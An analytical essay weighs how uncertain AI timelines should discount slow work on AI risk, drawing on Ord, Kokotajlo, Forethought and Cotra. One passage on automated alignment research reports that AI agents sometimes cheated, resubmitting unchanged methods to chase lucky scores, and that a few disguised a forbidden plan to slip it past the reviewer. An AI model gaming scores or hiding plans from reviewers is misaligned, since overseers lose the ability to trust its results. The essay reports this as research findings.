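Many important decisions are also made by groups, and a group can correct individual mistakes if its members make them independently. In the chocolate experiment, 31 per cent of people took the smaller reward when it was urgent. If five such people had each decided alone and then voted, a majority would have picked the smaller reward only about 18 per cent of the time. A discussion might do better, since only one person needs to ask how large each reward is. The advantage disappears if the members make the same mistake for the same reason, such as having all just read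 the same alarming forecast. Groups can also create spurious urgency, as when a foundation sets an application deadline that it could easily have set a month later.

Biases other than the mere urgency effect could also influence these choices, and some of them encourage delay. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang review biases that might distort how developers, safety researchers and policymakers think about AI. One is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind easily. Because nobody can remember an event that caused human extinction, people may underestimate the chance of one. People may also come to believe a claim because they hear it often, regardless of the evidence, whether it is a headline about AI catastrophe or a company's assurance that its products are safe.

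Davies and Roy-Stang also discuss base rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to how often something happens in general. For instance, a team planning a safety project might ignore how often similar projects have failed. The team would then underestimate how long the work will take and start too late, giving urgency too little weight.

The paper is a literature review, and its authors offer their claims about AI as proposals for researchers to test. They chose biases partly by how relevant each seemed. Researchers have named more than 200 biases and have no agreed way of relating them to one another, so a critic can find one to explain why other people are rushing and another to explain why they are complacent. Learning whether people who work on AI risk tend to rush or to be complacent would require studying their decisions directly.

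## How much an uncertain deadline should discount slow work

To judge whether people who choose near-term work are rushing, we need to know how much a possible deadline should reduce the value of slow work. That depends mainly on the probability that transformative AI will arrive before the work pays off. A single forecast date isn't enough to determine that probability, and Ord thinks it is a mistake to plan around one.

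### The case for broad timelines

Ord begins with the lasting disagreement among experts. When two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be nearer the truth about half the time. Someone who puts almost all their probability on two or three years is in effect claiming that their equals are hardly ever nearer the truth than they are. In his Forethought essay, Ord adds that forecasters come from different fields, and that no individual is well placed to judge all the evidence and rules of thumb they bring.

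This argument has less force for people who think they already have better evidence than most forecasters. The commenter on the Forethought essay who put 50 per cent on full automation of AI research within five years also put 25 per cent on it happening within two and a half years. The commenter wrote that deferring to other experts would widen this distribution a bit and move its median later. But it would also raise the chance of a very early arrival, so it made little difference overall.

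Ord also points out that people known for predicting early dates have wide distributions themselves. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company recklessly sets off a rapid cycle of AI improving AI. When Ord wrote, in March 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27 per cent chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his central 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

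Older forecasts are just as spread out. Ord cites Epoch AI's 2023 summary of the leading estimates, in which every 80 per cent interval was at least 50 years wide. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the combined forecasts had intervals running from years to centuries.

Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years. But he and Kokotajlo are forecasting different thresholds. Ord's is transformative AI, which on his definition could also take over the world if it were misaligned. Kokotajlo's, which he and his colleagues call "top-expert-dominating AI" in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), concerns only what an AI can do. A company could reach that threshold well before the effects spread through the world, so the eight-year gap between their medians probably overstates their disagreement.

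One reader objected that Ord's threshold was vague and that its parts might be met years apart. Ord agreed, but replied that if he forecast something more precise, such as when AI could do 99 per cent of remote jobs, he would also have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline for solving alignment.

### The discount rule

Suppose a project produces nothing until its payoff lag has passed and then produces its whole payoff at once. Suppose also that it is worthless if transformative AI arrives first. Let *V* be the payoff if the project finishes in time, *L* the payoff lag, and *S*(*L*) the probability that transformative AI arrives more than *L* years from now. The project yields *V* with probability *S*(*L*) and nothing otherwise, so:

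expected value = *V* × *S*(*L*)

*S*(*L*) is the project's survival probability. If this is 60 per cent, the project has 60 per cent of the value it would have without a deadline.

Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then allow another year or more for it to influence people. After *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he thought there wasn't enough time for another. But he gives only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a new book would retain 80 per cent of its value. He now thinks he overestimated the argument against writing one.

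To match work that takes effect immediately, Ord's book must be worth 1.25 times as much, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Whether he should write it still depends on what else he could do. In general, slow work must be worth 1/*S*(*L*) times as much as immediate work to match it. If the alternative also takes time, the slow project must be worth more by the ratio of the alternative's survival probability to its own.

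The published summary of *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives a wider range for the loss, with a five-year project losing perhaps 20 per cent or even 50 per cent of its expected value. Even at 50 per cent, the project needs to be only twice as good as immediate work to match it, and the summary's examples of worthwhile slow projects have 10 or 100 times the impact. The deadline will seldom change which project is better if slow projects like these are common, but it often will if slow projects are usually only slightly better than fast ones.

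Someone who treats their median date as a fixed deadline will value projects on either side of it very differently. With a median of 2038, they would count a project that pays off in 2037 at full value and one that pays off in 2039 as worthless, although both have a roughly even chance of being in time.

Averaging dates causes a similar error. Suppose one expert is sure that transformative AI will come in 2028, another is sure of 2048, and a funder trusts them equally. A project that pays off in 2036 has a survival probability of 50 per cent, because it is too late if the first expert is right and in time if the second is. But it looks safe if the funder averages the two dates, which gives 2038. The funder should average the experts' survival probabilities instead. Ord suggests something like this when he says people could do a lot worse than mixing the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Erdil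 and Ajeya Cotra.

### What earlier dates imply

The discount is larger for people who expect AI sooner. Ord divides Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution by US presidential term: 28 per cent in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that, and 24 per cent later still. That leaves a 37 per cent chance that AI arrives after the next term. Work that takes effect only then has to be about 2.7 times as good as work that takes effect at once to be equally worthwhile.

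The table applies the rule to both distributions. The multiples in the last column are arithmetic, and neither forecaster published them.

| Forecaster | Date of payoff | Chance that AI arrives later | Multiple needed to match immediate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2029 | 90% | 1.1 |
| Ord | 2031 | 80% | 1.25 |
| Ord | 2038 | 50% | 2 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2029 | 72% | 1.4 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2033 | 37% | 2.7 |
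| Kokotajlo | January 2037 | 24% | 4.2 |

Both distributions are broad, but they give quite different discounts. Broad timelines rule out only the extremes of treating slow work as worthless or as perfectly safe. The discount depends on how likely the deadline is to arrive before the work produces results, and a broad distribution can still put most of the probability in the next few years.

Kokotajlo now expects AI sooner than he did in March. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post he co-wrote in November, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would reach his threshold before 2028. On those figures, work that pays off at the start of 2028, little more than a year after the post, would have to be 1.5 to 2.9 times as good as immediate work to be equally worthwhile. The group also expected that in 2027 AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers,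 but the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought this less likely than not. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter research tasks than such forecasts imply.

Forecasts like these also need adjusting before anyone uses them as survival probabilities. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said that its forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and admitted that it had not made this clear before. A forecast with that assumption leaves out the chance that governments or companies will slow AI down, so it makes slow work look less likely to finish in time than it is.

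Suppose Kokotajlo's March figures rest on the same assumption, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to delay AI past January 2033. The survival probability is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.37, or about 50 per cent, and the required multiple falls from 2.7 to 2. The 20 per cent is illustrative, but someone who thinks a long slowdown is likely should discount slow work much less than the published forecasts imply.

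### Working back from a choice to a probability

The same arithmetic can test whether people's choices fit their stated timelines. Suppose someone thinks slow work is worth *k* times as much as the immediate alternative, but turns it down only because AI might arrive first. They are acting as if the survival probability were below 1/*k*.

For example, a researcher might think that founding a training programme would be worth ten times as much as writing policy briefings, but decline because there isn't time. That choice implies a survival probability below 10 per cent. If the programme would pay off by January 2037, its survival probability is 24 per cent even on Kokotajlo's March figures. A researcher who accepts those figures but still declines is giving the deadline more weight than their own beliefs support.

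The test can also catch the opposite error, which is giving the deadline too little weight. If the programme were worth only twice as much as the briefings, a survival probability of 24 per cent would leave it with less than half their value. A researcher who accepted Kokotajlo's figures and still chose the programme would be making that error.

For the test to be fair, *k* must include the ordinary risk of failure. A programme that would be worth 20 times as much if it succeeded, but has a 1 in 4 chance of success, has a *k* of 5. People who leave out this risk will wrongly accuse others of overweighting urgency.

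The person may also have other reasons for their choice. The forum commenter with the five-year median thinks most people should focus on early arrival. By the rule alone, a five-year project would need to be only twice as good as immediate work, which many slow projects might be. But the commenter also believes the same effort achieves more if AI comes early, which the rule leaves out. So if a choice fails the test, the chance of being too late can't justify it alone, and the person has to say what else does.

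### Losses that are only partial

It is too harsh to assume that work becomes worthless when transformative AI arrives, and Ord himself predicts only disruption. If a project keeps a fraction *r* of its value when AI arrives first, its expected value is:

*V* × [*S*(*L*) + *r* × (1 − *S*(*L*))]

With a survival probability of 37 per cent and *r* at 0.3, the project retains about 56 per cent of its value rather than 37 per cent, so it has to be only 1.8 times as good as immediate work.

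The right value of *r* depends on the project and on what happens when AI arrives. A method for aligning AI is of little use once a misaligned system has taken control. But officials with years of experience in AI policy could still help if AI had doubled the pace of research without causing a catastrophe. The choice of threshold also matters. Ord thinks that even a superintelligent AI might need six months to 20 years to gain the experience for senior jobs, depending on the job. Work that came too late for Kokotajlo's threshold might therefore still influence how governments and companies use the technology.

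Many projects also deliver some of their value before they finish. A doctoral student can publish useful papers before finishing, and a training programme can place its first graduates while it is still small. The expected value of such a project is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the survival probability for the date when it comes. For example, a programme might deliver a quarter of its value after three years, another quarter after five and the rest after twelve. On Ord's figures, it would retain 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 68 per cent of its value. If everything came after twelve years, it would retain only 50 per cent.

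A founder can sometimes reorder the work to take advantage of this. Someone building a research field could run a summer school in the first year and write the textbook later. Someone writing a book has fewer such options, because most of its influence has to wait for publication.

Other corrections make slow work look worse. Projects often run late, and a delay lowers the survival probability. On Ord's figures, a research field that is sure to mature after five years retains 80 per cent of its value, while one with an even chance of maturing after five years or after twelve retains 65 per cent.

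Slow work may also lose value because the world changes in the meantime. Ord imagines that by 2035 a financial bubble may have burst and brought down today's leading AI companies, US restrictions on selling chips to China may have led China to build a strong chip industry of its own, and high unemployment may have changed what the public wants from regulation. Someone who spends seven years gaining influence inside one company could finish before transformative AI and still achieve little if another company has taken the lead. If a five-year project has an 80 per cent chance of finishing in time, and its target has a 50 per cent chance of still mattering by then, the project retains 40 per cent of its value.

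For this reason, Ord recommends that people who take late arrival seriously be less keen on approaches tailored to today's world and more open to ones that wouldn't work yet. A treaty that no government would sign in 2026 might become popular after several years of job losses. For projects like that, waiting can increase the benefit.

### Payoffs that grow with time

Some slow work becomes more valuable the longer it runs. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to help others. More than 10,000 people had joined by 2026, and Ord says that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

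That is weak evidence about what a new organisation would achieve. Ord chose a success, and founders of organisations that stalled could give very different figures. Some members would probably have donated without joining, so the organisation can't take credit for everything they gave. Still, it shows that a project can look poor after three years and excellent after seventeen.

Building for another year before using a programme's work risks being too late, but it is worthwhile if the programme's value grows by a larger factor than the survival probability shrinks. On Kokotajlo's March figures, the survival probability falls from 72 per cent in January 2029 to 37 per cent in January 2033, so the programme's value would have to grow by about 18 per cent a year to break even. Over the following four years, the break-even rate is about 11 per cent a year. On Ord's figures, it is about 7 per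 cent a year between 2031 and 2038.

Often nobody can choose when to stop building, and the payoff depends on how far the project has grown when AI arrives. Imagine a research field that doubles in value every presidential term. It is worth 1 if AI arrives in the current term, 2 in the next, 4 in the one after that and 8 if AI arrives later still. On Kokotajlo's March figures, its expected value is:

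0.28 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.13 × 4 + 0.24 × 8 = 3.42

A steady project that is worth 3 whenever AI arrives does better than the research field in 63 per cent of cases, but the field has the higher expected value. More than half of that value comes from the 24 per cent chance that AI arrives after January 2037. If the field stopped growing once its value reached 4, its expected value would fall to 2.46, below the steady project's 3. Someone who relies on growth to justify slow work therefore needs a reason to think the growth will last.

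### How often slow work should win

Ord considers people who at first ignore AI timelines and conclude that their best option is one that takes 5 to 10 years to pay off. He guesses that it would remain their best option about half the time once they took timelines into account, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He gives no data on how often this is true.

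The estimate applies only to people whose best option was slow to begin with. It doesn't mean that half of all work on AI risk should be slow.

The discount rule shows roughly what would have to be true for the guess to be right. On Ord's forecast, work with a lag of 5 to 10 years must be 1.25 to 2 times as good as immediate work to be worth choosing. If the typical person's best option is twice as good as their second best, slow work would meet this threshold at least half the time. But Ord also thinks direct work on AI safety has extra value now because few people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of being too late. If that doubled the value of immediate work, slow work would have to be 2.5 to 4 times as good, and fewer slow options would qualify.

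People who expect AI earlier should also settle on a lower share. On Kokotajlo's March figures, a project begun that month with a lag of just under seven years had to be 2.7 times as good as immediate work, before any allowance for neglect. Most slow projects would fail that test if people's best options are typically twice as good as their second-best ones, but most would pass if they are typically five times as good. So the answer depends at least as much on how unequal people's options are as on when AI will arrive. Forecasters have studied only the arrival date in detail.

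## Arguments for putting work that pays off soon first

The discount rule leaves out leverage, the expected impact of an effort if a particular timeline is correct. Many people who favour near-term work think leverage is highest if AI comes early.

Even someone who thinks AI is unlikely to arrive early can have good reason to focus on that possibility, if work would achieve much more in that case. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within four years, and effort achieves four times as much if it does. Early arrival then contributes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units of expected impact, and later arrival contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The two possibilities deserve equal weight, although later arrival is four times as likely. Broad timelines alone therefore don't refute the case for near-term work.

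A January 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum made that case. It noted that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both expected artificial general intelligence within three years, and that almost everyone the author knew of with longer timelines had moved sharply towards shorter ones. The author thought there was a good chance that "crunch time" had begun, the last months or years before transformative AI, when effort matters most. The post therefore advised people to heavily discount plans that needed several years of work. It argued that even someone who put only 30 per cent on AI arriving in under four years might make preparing for that a top priority, because doing so often takes little away from preparing for later arrival. The post also warned of groupthink, and its recommended projects included building a mass movement, which is usually slow work.

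### Fewer people to share the work

If AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that each of them will therefore contribute more. This assumes diminishing returns, which is plausible because people tend to take the best opportunities first.

The advantage could be large. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10 to 25 per cent a year. If work on AI safety grew at that rate, there would be two to six times as much of it in 2035 as in 2027. If each doubling of the total effort also brought the same benefit, one extra researcher would achieve two to six times as much in 2027 as in 2035.

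But a contribution can grow too. If someone recruits and trains others, their recruits may multiply as fast as the rest of the field. Their share of the total effort would then be the same in 2035 as in 2027. If each doubling of total effort brings the same benefit, the impact of a small contribution depends only on its share, so early arrival would give them no extra leverage. It would still give extra leverage to someone whose work doesn't compound, such as a researcher testing this year's models for dangerous behaviour.

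This reply is weaker if governments take up the problem, because they could add effort much faster than any recruiter could. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) borrows this point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expects many more people, including world leaders, to get involved if timelines are long.

*Timelines to what?* proposes that people ask when they can best influence how AI turns out, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. It reports Greenblatt's rough answer, which puts 15 per cent of "decision importance" before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036 and 40 per cent later. On those figures alone, a master's degree looks better than starting work at once, because the years after graduation matter more than the years spent studying. tlevin then argues that leverage greatly changes this result.

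For the years before 2029 to outweigh everything afterwards, effort aimed at them would have to achieve about 5.7 times as much as effort aimed at later years. For the years before 2033, the multiple is only 1.5. Neglect could easily make earlier effort 1.5 times as effective, but would make it 5.7 times as effective only if the field were growing at close to the fastest rate in Forethought's range. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's figures therefore has a much better case for concentrating on the next six years than on the next two.

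### A future that resembles the present

People can plan better for a world they already know. If AI arrives in 2028, it will probably come from one of today's leading companies and resemble today's systems, so researchers can test their methods on similar systems now. Delaney points out that it is less clear what anyone should be doing now if AI arrives after a long downturn or through a different technology. The forum commenter with a five-year median adds that people think more concretely about events that are close.

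Even the near future can be hard to predict, though. The January 2025 post predicted that outsiders would have less and less access to the best models, and concluded that working inside AI companies was perhaps more important than ever. A commenter replied that the past year had pointed the other way, because openly available models had moved closer to the best ones and researchers inside the companies seemed mostly worse placed to do research than those outside. The disagreement was about where a safety researcher should work that same year.

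Conditions in the near future can also be predictably unfavourable. Delaney notes that someone who thinks the Trump administration is unlikely to listen to arguments for AI safety rules may do better to plan for longer timelines.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord made a version of the predictability argument but drew a different conclusion from it. He called the problem nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer, then discover that another part of the problem mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

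Ord thought people should not wait but begin with work that would be useful whatever form the threat took: checking that the movement was heading in the right direction, training people, improving organisations and recruiting. Work on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. He also saw some reasons to do technical research early, such as finding out whether a risk was credible and winning academic respect for the subject, but these too would guide or expand later work.

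The difficulty of predicting the future is a strong argument against slow work aimed at one imagined scenario, but a much weaker one against slow work that builds money, skills or influence. *Timelines to what?* similarly notes that researchers preparing for a distant situation have to guess what it will be, whereas a master's degree is useful in many situations.

Ord's essay supports early groundwork less strongly now than when he wrote it. He cited a survey in which AI experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, while a group of leading researchers gave 2050. Those dates left 25 to 35 years. A movement growing by 15 per cent a year would become about 66 times as large in 30 years, but only about five times as large in the 12 years between 2026 and Ord's current median of 2038. He also recommended putting more effort into groundwork "over the next decade" and more into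 research on specific risks after that. That decade ended in 2024, so anyone following his original schedule should already be moving towards research on specific risks.

### Danger concentrated in early arrival

Early AI may be more dangerous as well as more neglected. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI arrives by 2030. If it does, it has a 30 per cent chance of taking control from humanity, compared with 5 per cent if it arrives later. The total risk is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10 per cent, and early arrival accounts for 60 per cent of it. Delaney suggests that people who think the overall risk is low should expect much of it to come from unusually short timelines.

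Forethought gives several reasons to expect more danger if AI comes early. Fewer people will have worked on the problem, and AI may improve faster once it can do AI research. Developers hope to use weaker models they trust to monitor and train stronger ones, which is harder if each model is far more capable than the last. But today's systems learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to steer towards human values, and an early arrival is more likely to involve such a system. Forethought still thinks it quite likely that later arrival is safer overall.

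Even if most of the danger comes from AI arriving early, work may not be able to reduce that danger much. A project's effect depends partly on how likely a takeover already is. If a project changes the odds of a takeover by a small, fixed proportion, the probability *p* changes by an amount proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50 per cent and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 100 per cent.

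With the figures above, the project would reduce the risk about 4.4 times as much if AI arrived early, where *p* is 30 per cent, as if it arrived late, where *p* is 5 per cent. But a more pessimistic person might put *p* at 95 per cent for early arrival and 50 per cent for late arrival. The same project would then reduce the risk about 5.3 times as much if AI arrived late as if it arrived early. Delaney calls this reasoning "playing to your outs", a card-playing term for acting as though the cards you need will come.

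The argument from concentrated danger is persuasive for people who think early AI would be risky but survivable, but it can favour work that pays off later for those who think early AI would almost certainly be fatal. The forum commenter thinks riskier situations offer more leverage for most projects, but acknowledges that this depends on the size of the risk.

### Forethought's model of leverage

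Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Forethought includes this in its model by separating two kinds of impact:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of that future × probability of avoiding a takeover

A technique for detecting deceptive AI has takeover impact. Preventing a small group from using obedient AI to seize power has trajectory impact, because it makes the future better in cases where humans remain in control.

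The model compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. To estimate the value of a future without a takeover, two contributors, Mia and Will, each guessed the chance of avoiding each of four other failures. For each guess, they assumed that the world had avoided the failures above it in the table. The bottom row shows the product of the four chances.

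| Chance of | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
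| Relative value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. A slower transition would give institutions more time to respond, and the world would understand the problem better. The contributors think China and other authoritarian states would probably have more influence by 2045, which brings the estimate back down.

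Forethought also estimates that the value is 55 to 90 per cent higher on the 2035 timeline than on the 2045 timeline, but the top of that range seems to come from an error. The note gives Mia's total for 2045 as 0.14, while the four factors multiply to about 0.16. Correcting this makes the advantage roughly 60 to 75 per cent.

By these estimates, someone who could reduce the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would have higher leverage on the 2027 timeline only if they could reduce the risk there by more than 1.5 points. If they could reduce it by 2 points, their leverage would be a third higher on the 2027 timeline. They should still give the 2035 timeline more weight if they think it is twice as likely, because leverage doesn't account for how likely each timeline is.

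Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test, and should focus on AI arriving early. But it advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI comes soon, a shortage of skilled people will make it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively, because new organisations won't have had time to hire and train staff. By around 2035, funders could have built up more organisations and might be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers.

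Forethought tentatively recommends that people working on trajectory impact focus on timelines of about 2045. It thinks humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes late, so improvements to the future are more likely to count. It is unsure whether those improvements would be easier or harder to make in that case.

Under these recommendations, a heavy emphasis on near-term work is right for an experienced safety researcher but could be wrong for a foundation or for someone trying to prevent coups. The argument about 2027 applies to people who can do useful work now, so it is little help to a student who needs two years of training.

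The numbers are much less reliable than the distinction between the two kinds of impact. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says that making the estimates "on a different day" could have reversed the ranking of 2027 and 2035. Most of 2035's advantage comes from the estimated chances of good values and good reflection, which Mia calls "illegible guesses". Mia's estimates of the future's value are also roughly four to five times Will's, though an error that affected every date equally would cancel out when comparing timelines. Their agreement that 2035 is better is only modest evidence, since they evidently discussed the arguments together.

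### Switching to slow work later

Delaney argues from option value that people can move from short-term plans to long-term ones more easily than the reverse. AI may arrive when someone is halfway through a ten-year plan and has not yet achieved anything.

Postponing slow work means it will be too late if AI arrives after the original finishing date but before the new one. On Kokotajlo's March figures, a project that finishes in January 2033 has a 37 per cent chance of being in time. Starting four years later moves the finish to January 2037 and cuts the chance to 24 per cent, which removes about a third of the project's expected value.

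That loss may be worth accepting. Suppose the near-term work is worth 1 unit, is certain to pay off and can't be done later. If the slow project is worth 5 units, delaying it loses 0.13 × 5 = 0.65 units, so the near-term work should come first. If the slow project is worth 10 units, delaying it loses 1.3 units, so it should come first instead. The break-even point is about 7.7 units. On these assumptions, option value is a good argument for postponing slow projects that are a few times better than the near-term work, but not exceptional ones.

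The calculation also assumes that the project will take just as long whenever it starts. More money and people could shorten some projects, so less would be lost by waiting. But they can't do much to speed up serial work, whose steps must follow one another. If six years of a ten-year programme are serial work, the programme will take at least six years however much anyone spends. Delaney accepts that some long-term plans, such as building a community, can't be rushed at the end.

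Ord's 2014 essay argues that serial work should start early because each stage depends on the one before, as each storey of a skyscraper rests on the one below. He was less certain of this argument than of his others for starting early. The business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how far ahead research needed to begin. Much technical work may therefore be able to wait a few years. Such a delay is harder to justify for work that depends on people gaining seniority or on rival governments learning to trust each other.

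People who put fast work first also need a way of knowing when to switch to slow work. If AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year until it arrives, then after four years without it, the outlook for the next four is the same as it was at the start. Someone who postponed slow work because AI might be close would have the same reason to postpone it again, and could go on doing so indefinitely. Their promise to do slow work later is credible only if they can name something that would change their mind, such as AI progress falling below a stated rate.

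People who start with slow work can sometimes switch to urgent work easily. An official who has spent six years gaining influence can use it in an emergency, and a funder who has built up savings can spend them quickly. Ord thought such general-purpose resources were especially valuable early because people could direct them to whatever turned out to matter. A specialist in one company's safety rules may have more trouble changing plans. Flexibility is therefore a reason to choose work whose results people can reuse, and some of that work is slow.

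### Leaving slow research to AI

Another argument for concentrating on the near term is that future AI systems could do the slow research. If they can complete ten years of work in one, there is less reason to start that work today. People should instead try to make the first such systems safe enough to use.

Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, she described a crunch time that begins when AI has automated AI research and might, by default, leave about 12 months before AI became uncontrollably powerful. She hopes companies will use much of their AI labour in that period on alignment and on defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and she is fairly optimistic about this plan. With so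 little time, she would favour very short-term work over work with a long lead time, "at least at crunch time, if not before".

AI can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in smaller models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass safety rules. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the results.

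For all ten problems, the best method improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents found a method better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

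The comparison favours the agents because the humans had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct comparison. Two of the three list Anthropic as an affiliation, so they were evaluating their own company's product. But even if the agents were somewhat worse than people, they would be much cheaper, at about $4 an hour against the $150 paid to each researcher.

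These results provide little evidence about slow work, because the agents took over a task that was already fast. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, and a set of tests scored it. If AI will soon do such experiments cheaply, the effort people now put into similar experiments will lose the most value, which weakens the case for some near-term work.

Starting a new line of theoretical research is different, because nobody has a test that tells a good theory from a bad one. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research whose quality is hard to judge. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks, since people's flawed judgement may let mistakes through. Even with clear scores, 39 of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating. In most of those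 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer wouldn't recognise it.

Having to work in sequence may slow AI less than it slows people. Cotra expects deep theoretical problems to require several insights, each building on the last, so a hundred AI systems working in parallel would still have to find them in order. But if each insight took a system a week, four would take only a month. It may be harder to find people able to check the results. Training them could take years, which is a reason to start building a research field before AI can do the research.

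AI is likely to save even less time on work that depends on building things or getting people to agree. Cotra's examples include stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, which takes a long time to set up. AI could help design an agreement between the United States and China, but officials from both countries would probably still have to meet, negotiate and decide whether to accept it. She thinks people need years to get used to the idea of such a treaty before they will consider it. She advises asking what AI will be worst at during crunch time and doing more of that now. Someone who expects AI soon would therefore favour certain kinds of slow work, provided they can finish it in time.

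The plan can also fail for research that AI could do well. AI might become excellent at improving AI before it is useful for anything else, or the useful stage might last only weeks. Cotra thinks the most likely failure is that companies won't redirect enough of their AI labour to safety, because competitors will be close behind. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant workers might assign only 100 to safety. When she spoke, in October 2025, the companies had made no numerical commitments.

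Foundations might also struggle to get the best AI systems, because companies might keep them to themselves or charge too much. A funder that only saves its money for crunch time is relying on someone to sell it what it needs. Cotra suggests that a funder could guard against high prices by owning computer chips or shares in chipmakers.

Cotra would much prefer the transition to take 10 or 20 years instead of one. If governments arranged that, people could begin a lot of slow work during crunch time, with AI's help. But governments would need to agree on the slowdown first, and Cotra says public support for such an agreement takes years to build.

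## When a critical window claim is sound, and what its repetition shows

Cotra's plan, like many other arguments for hurrying, depends on a critical window, the limited time in which some action can work. A complete claim about such a window includes an action, a reason it would work now, an event that would end the chance, and a date or probability for that event. If any of these is missing, nobody can check the claim or judge how much other work it should displace.

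### A fixed date and "the next few years"

European Union leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Afterwards António Costa, the president of the European Council, said they would return to the subject on 5 February 2027, and that the EU's next long-term budget would be crucial to paying for European AI, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

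Suppose a campaigner wants some of that money to go to safety research and plans to lobby national governments for it. Lobbying could work now because member states are still fighting over competitiveness spending in the 2028–2034 budget, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. The chance would end with the February meeting, whose date is already known.

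Even this claim could be wrong, because the campaigner's chance ends with the meeting only if the leaders settle the question there. If they are still arguing in the summer, the campaigner has several more months.

A window can also close on a known date without much being lost. US Congress members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. The bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it when the two-year term ends on 3 January 2027, but sponsors often reintroduce lapsed bills. If advice on the bill is worth 10 units now and has a 60 per cent chance of being just as useful next year, waiting loses only 4 units on average.

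The claim that "the next few years are decisive" doesn't specify an action or an event that would close the window, so someone thinking of a treaty on superintelligence and someone thinking of Europe's chip industry can both agree with it. If nothing dramatic has happened by 2030, a believer can still say that the decisive choices were made and that their effects haven't appeared yet.

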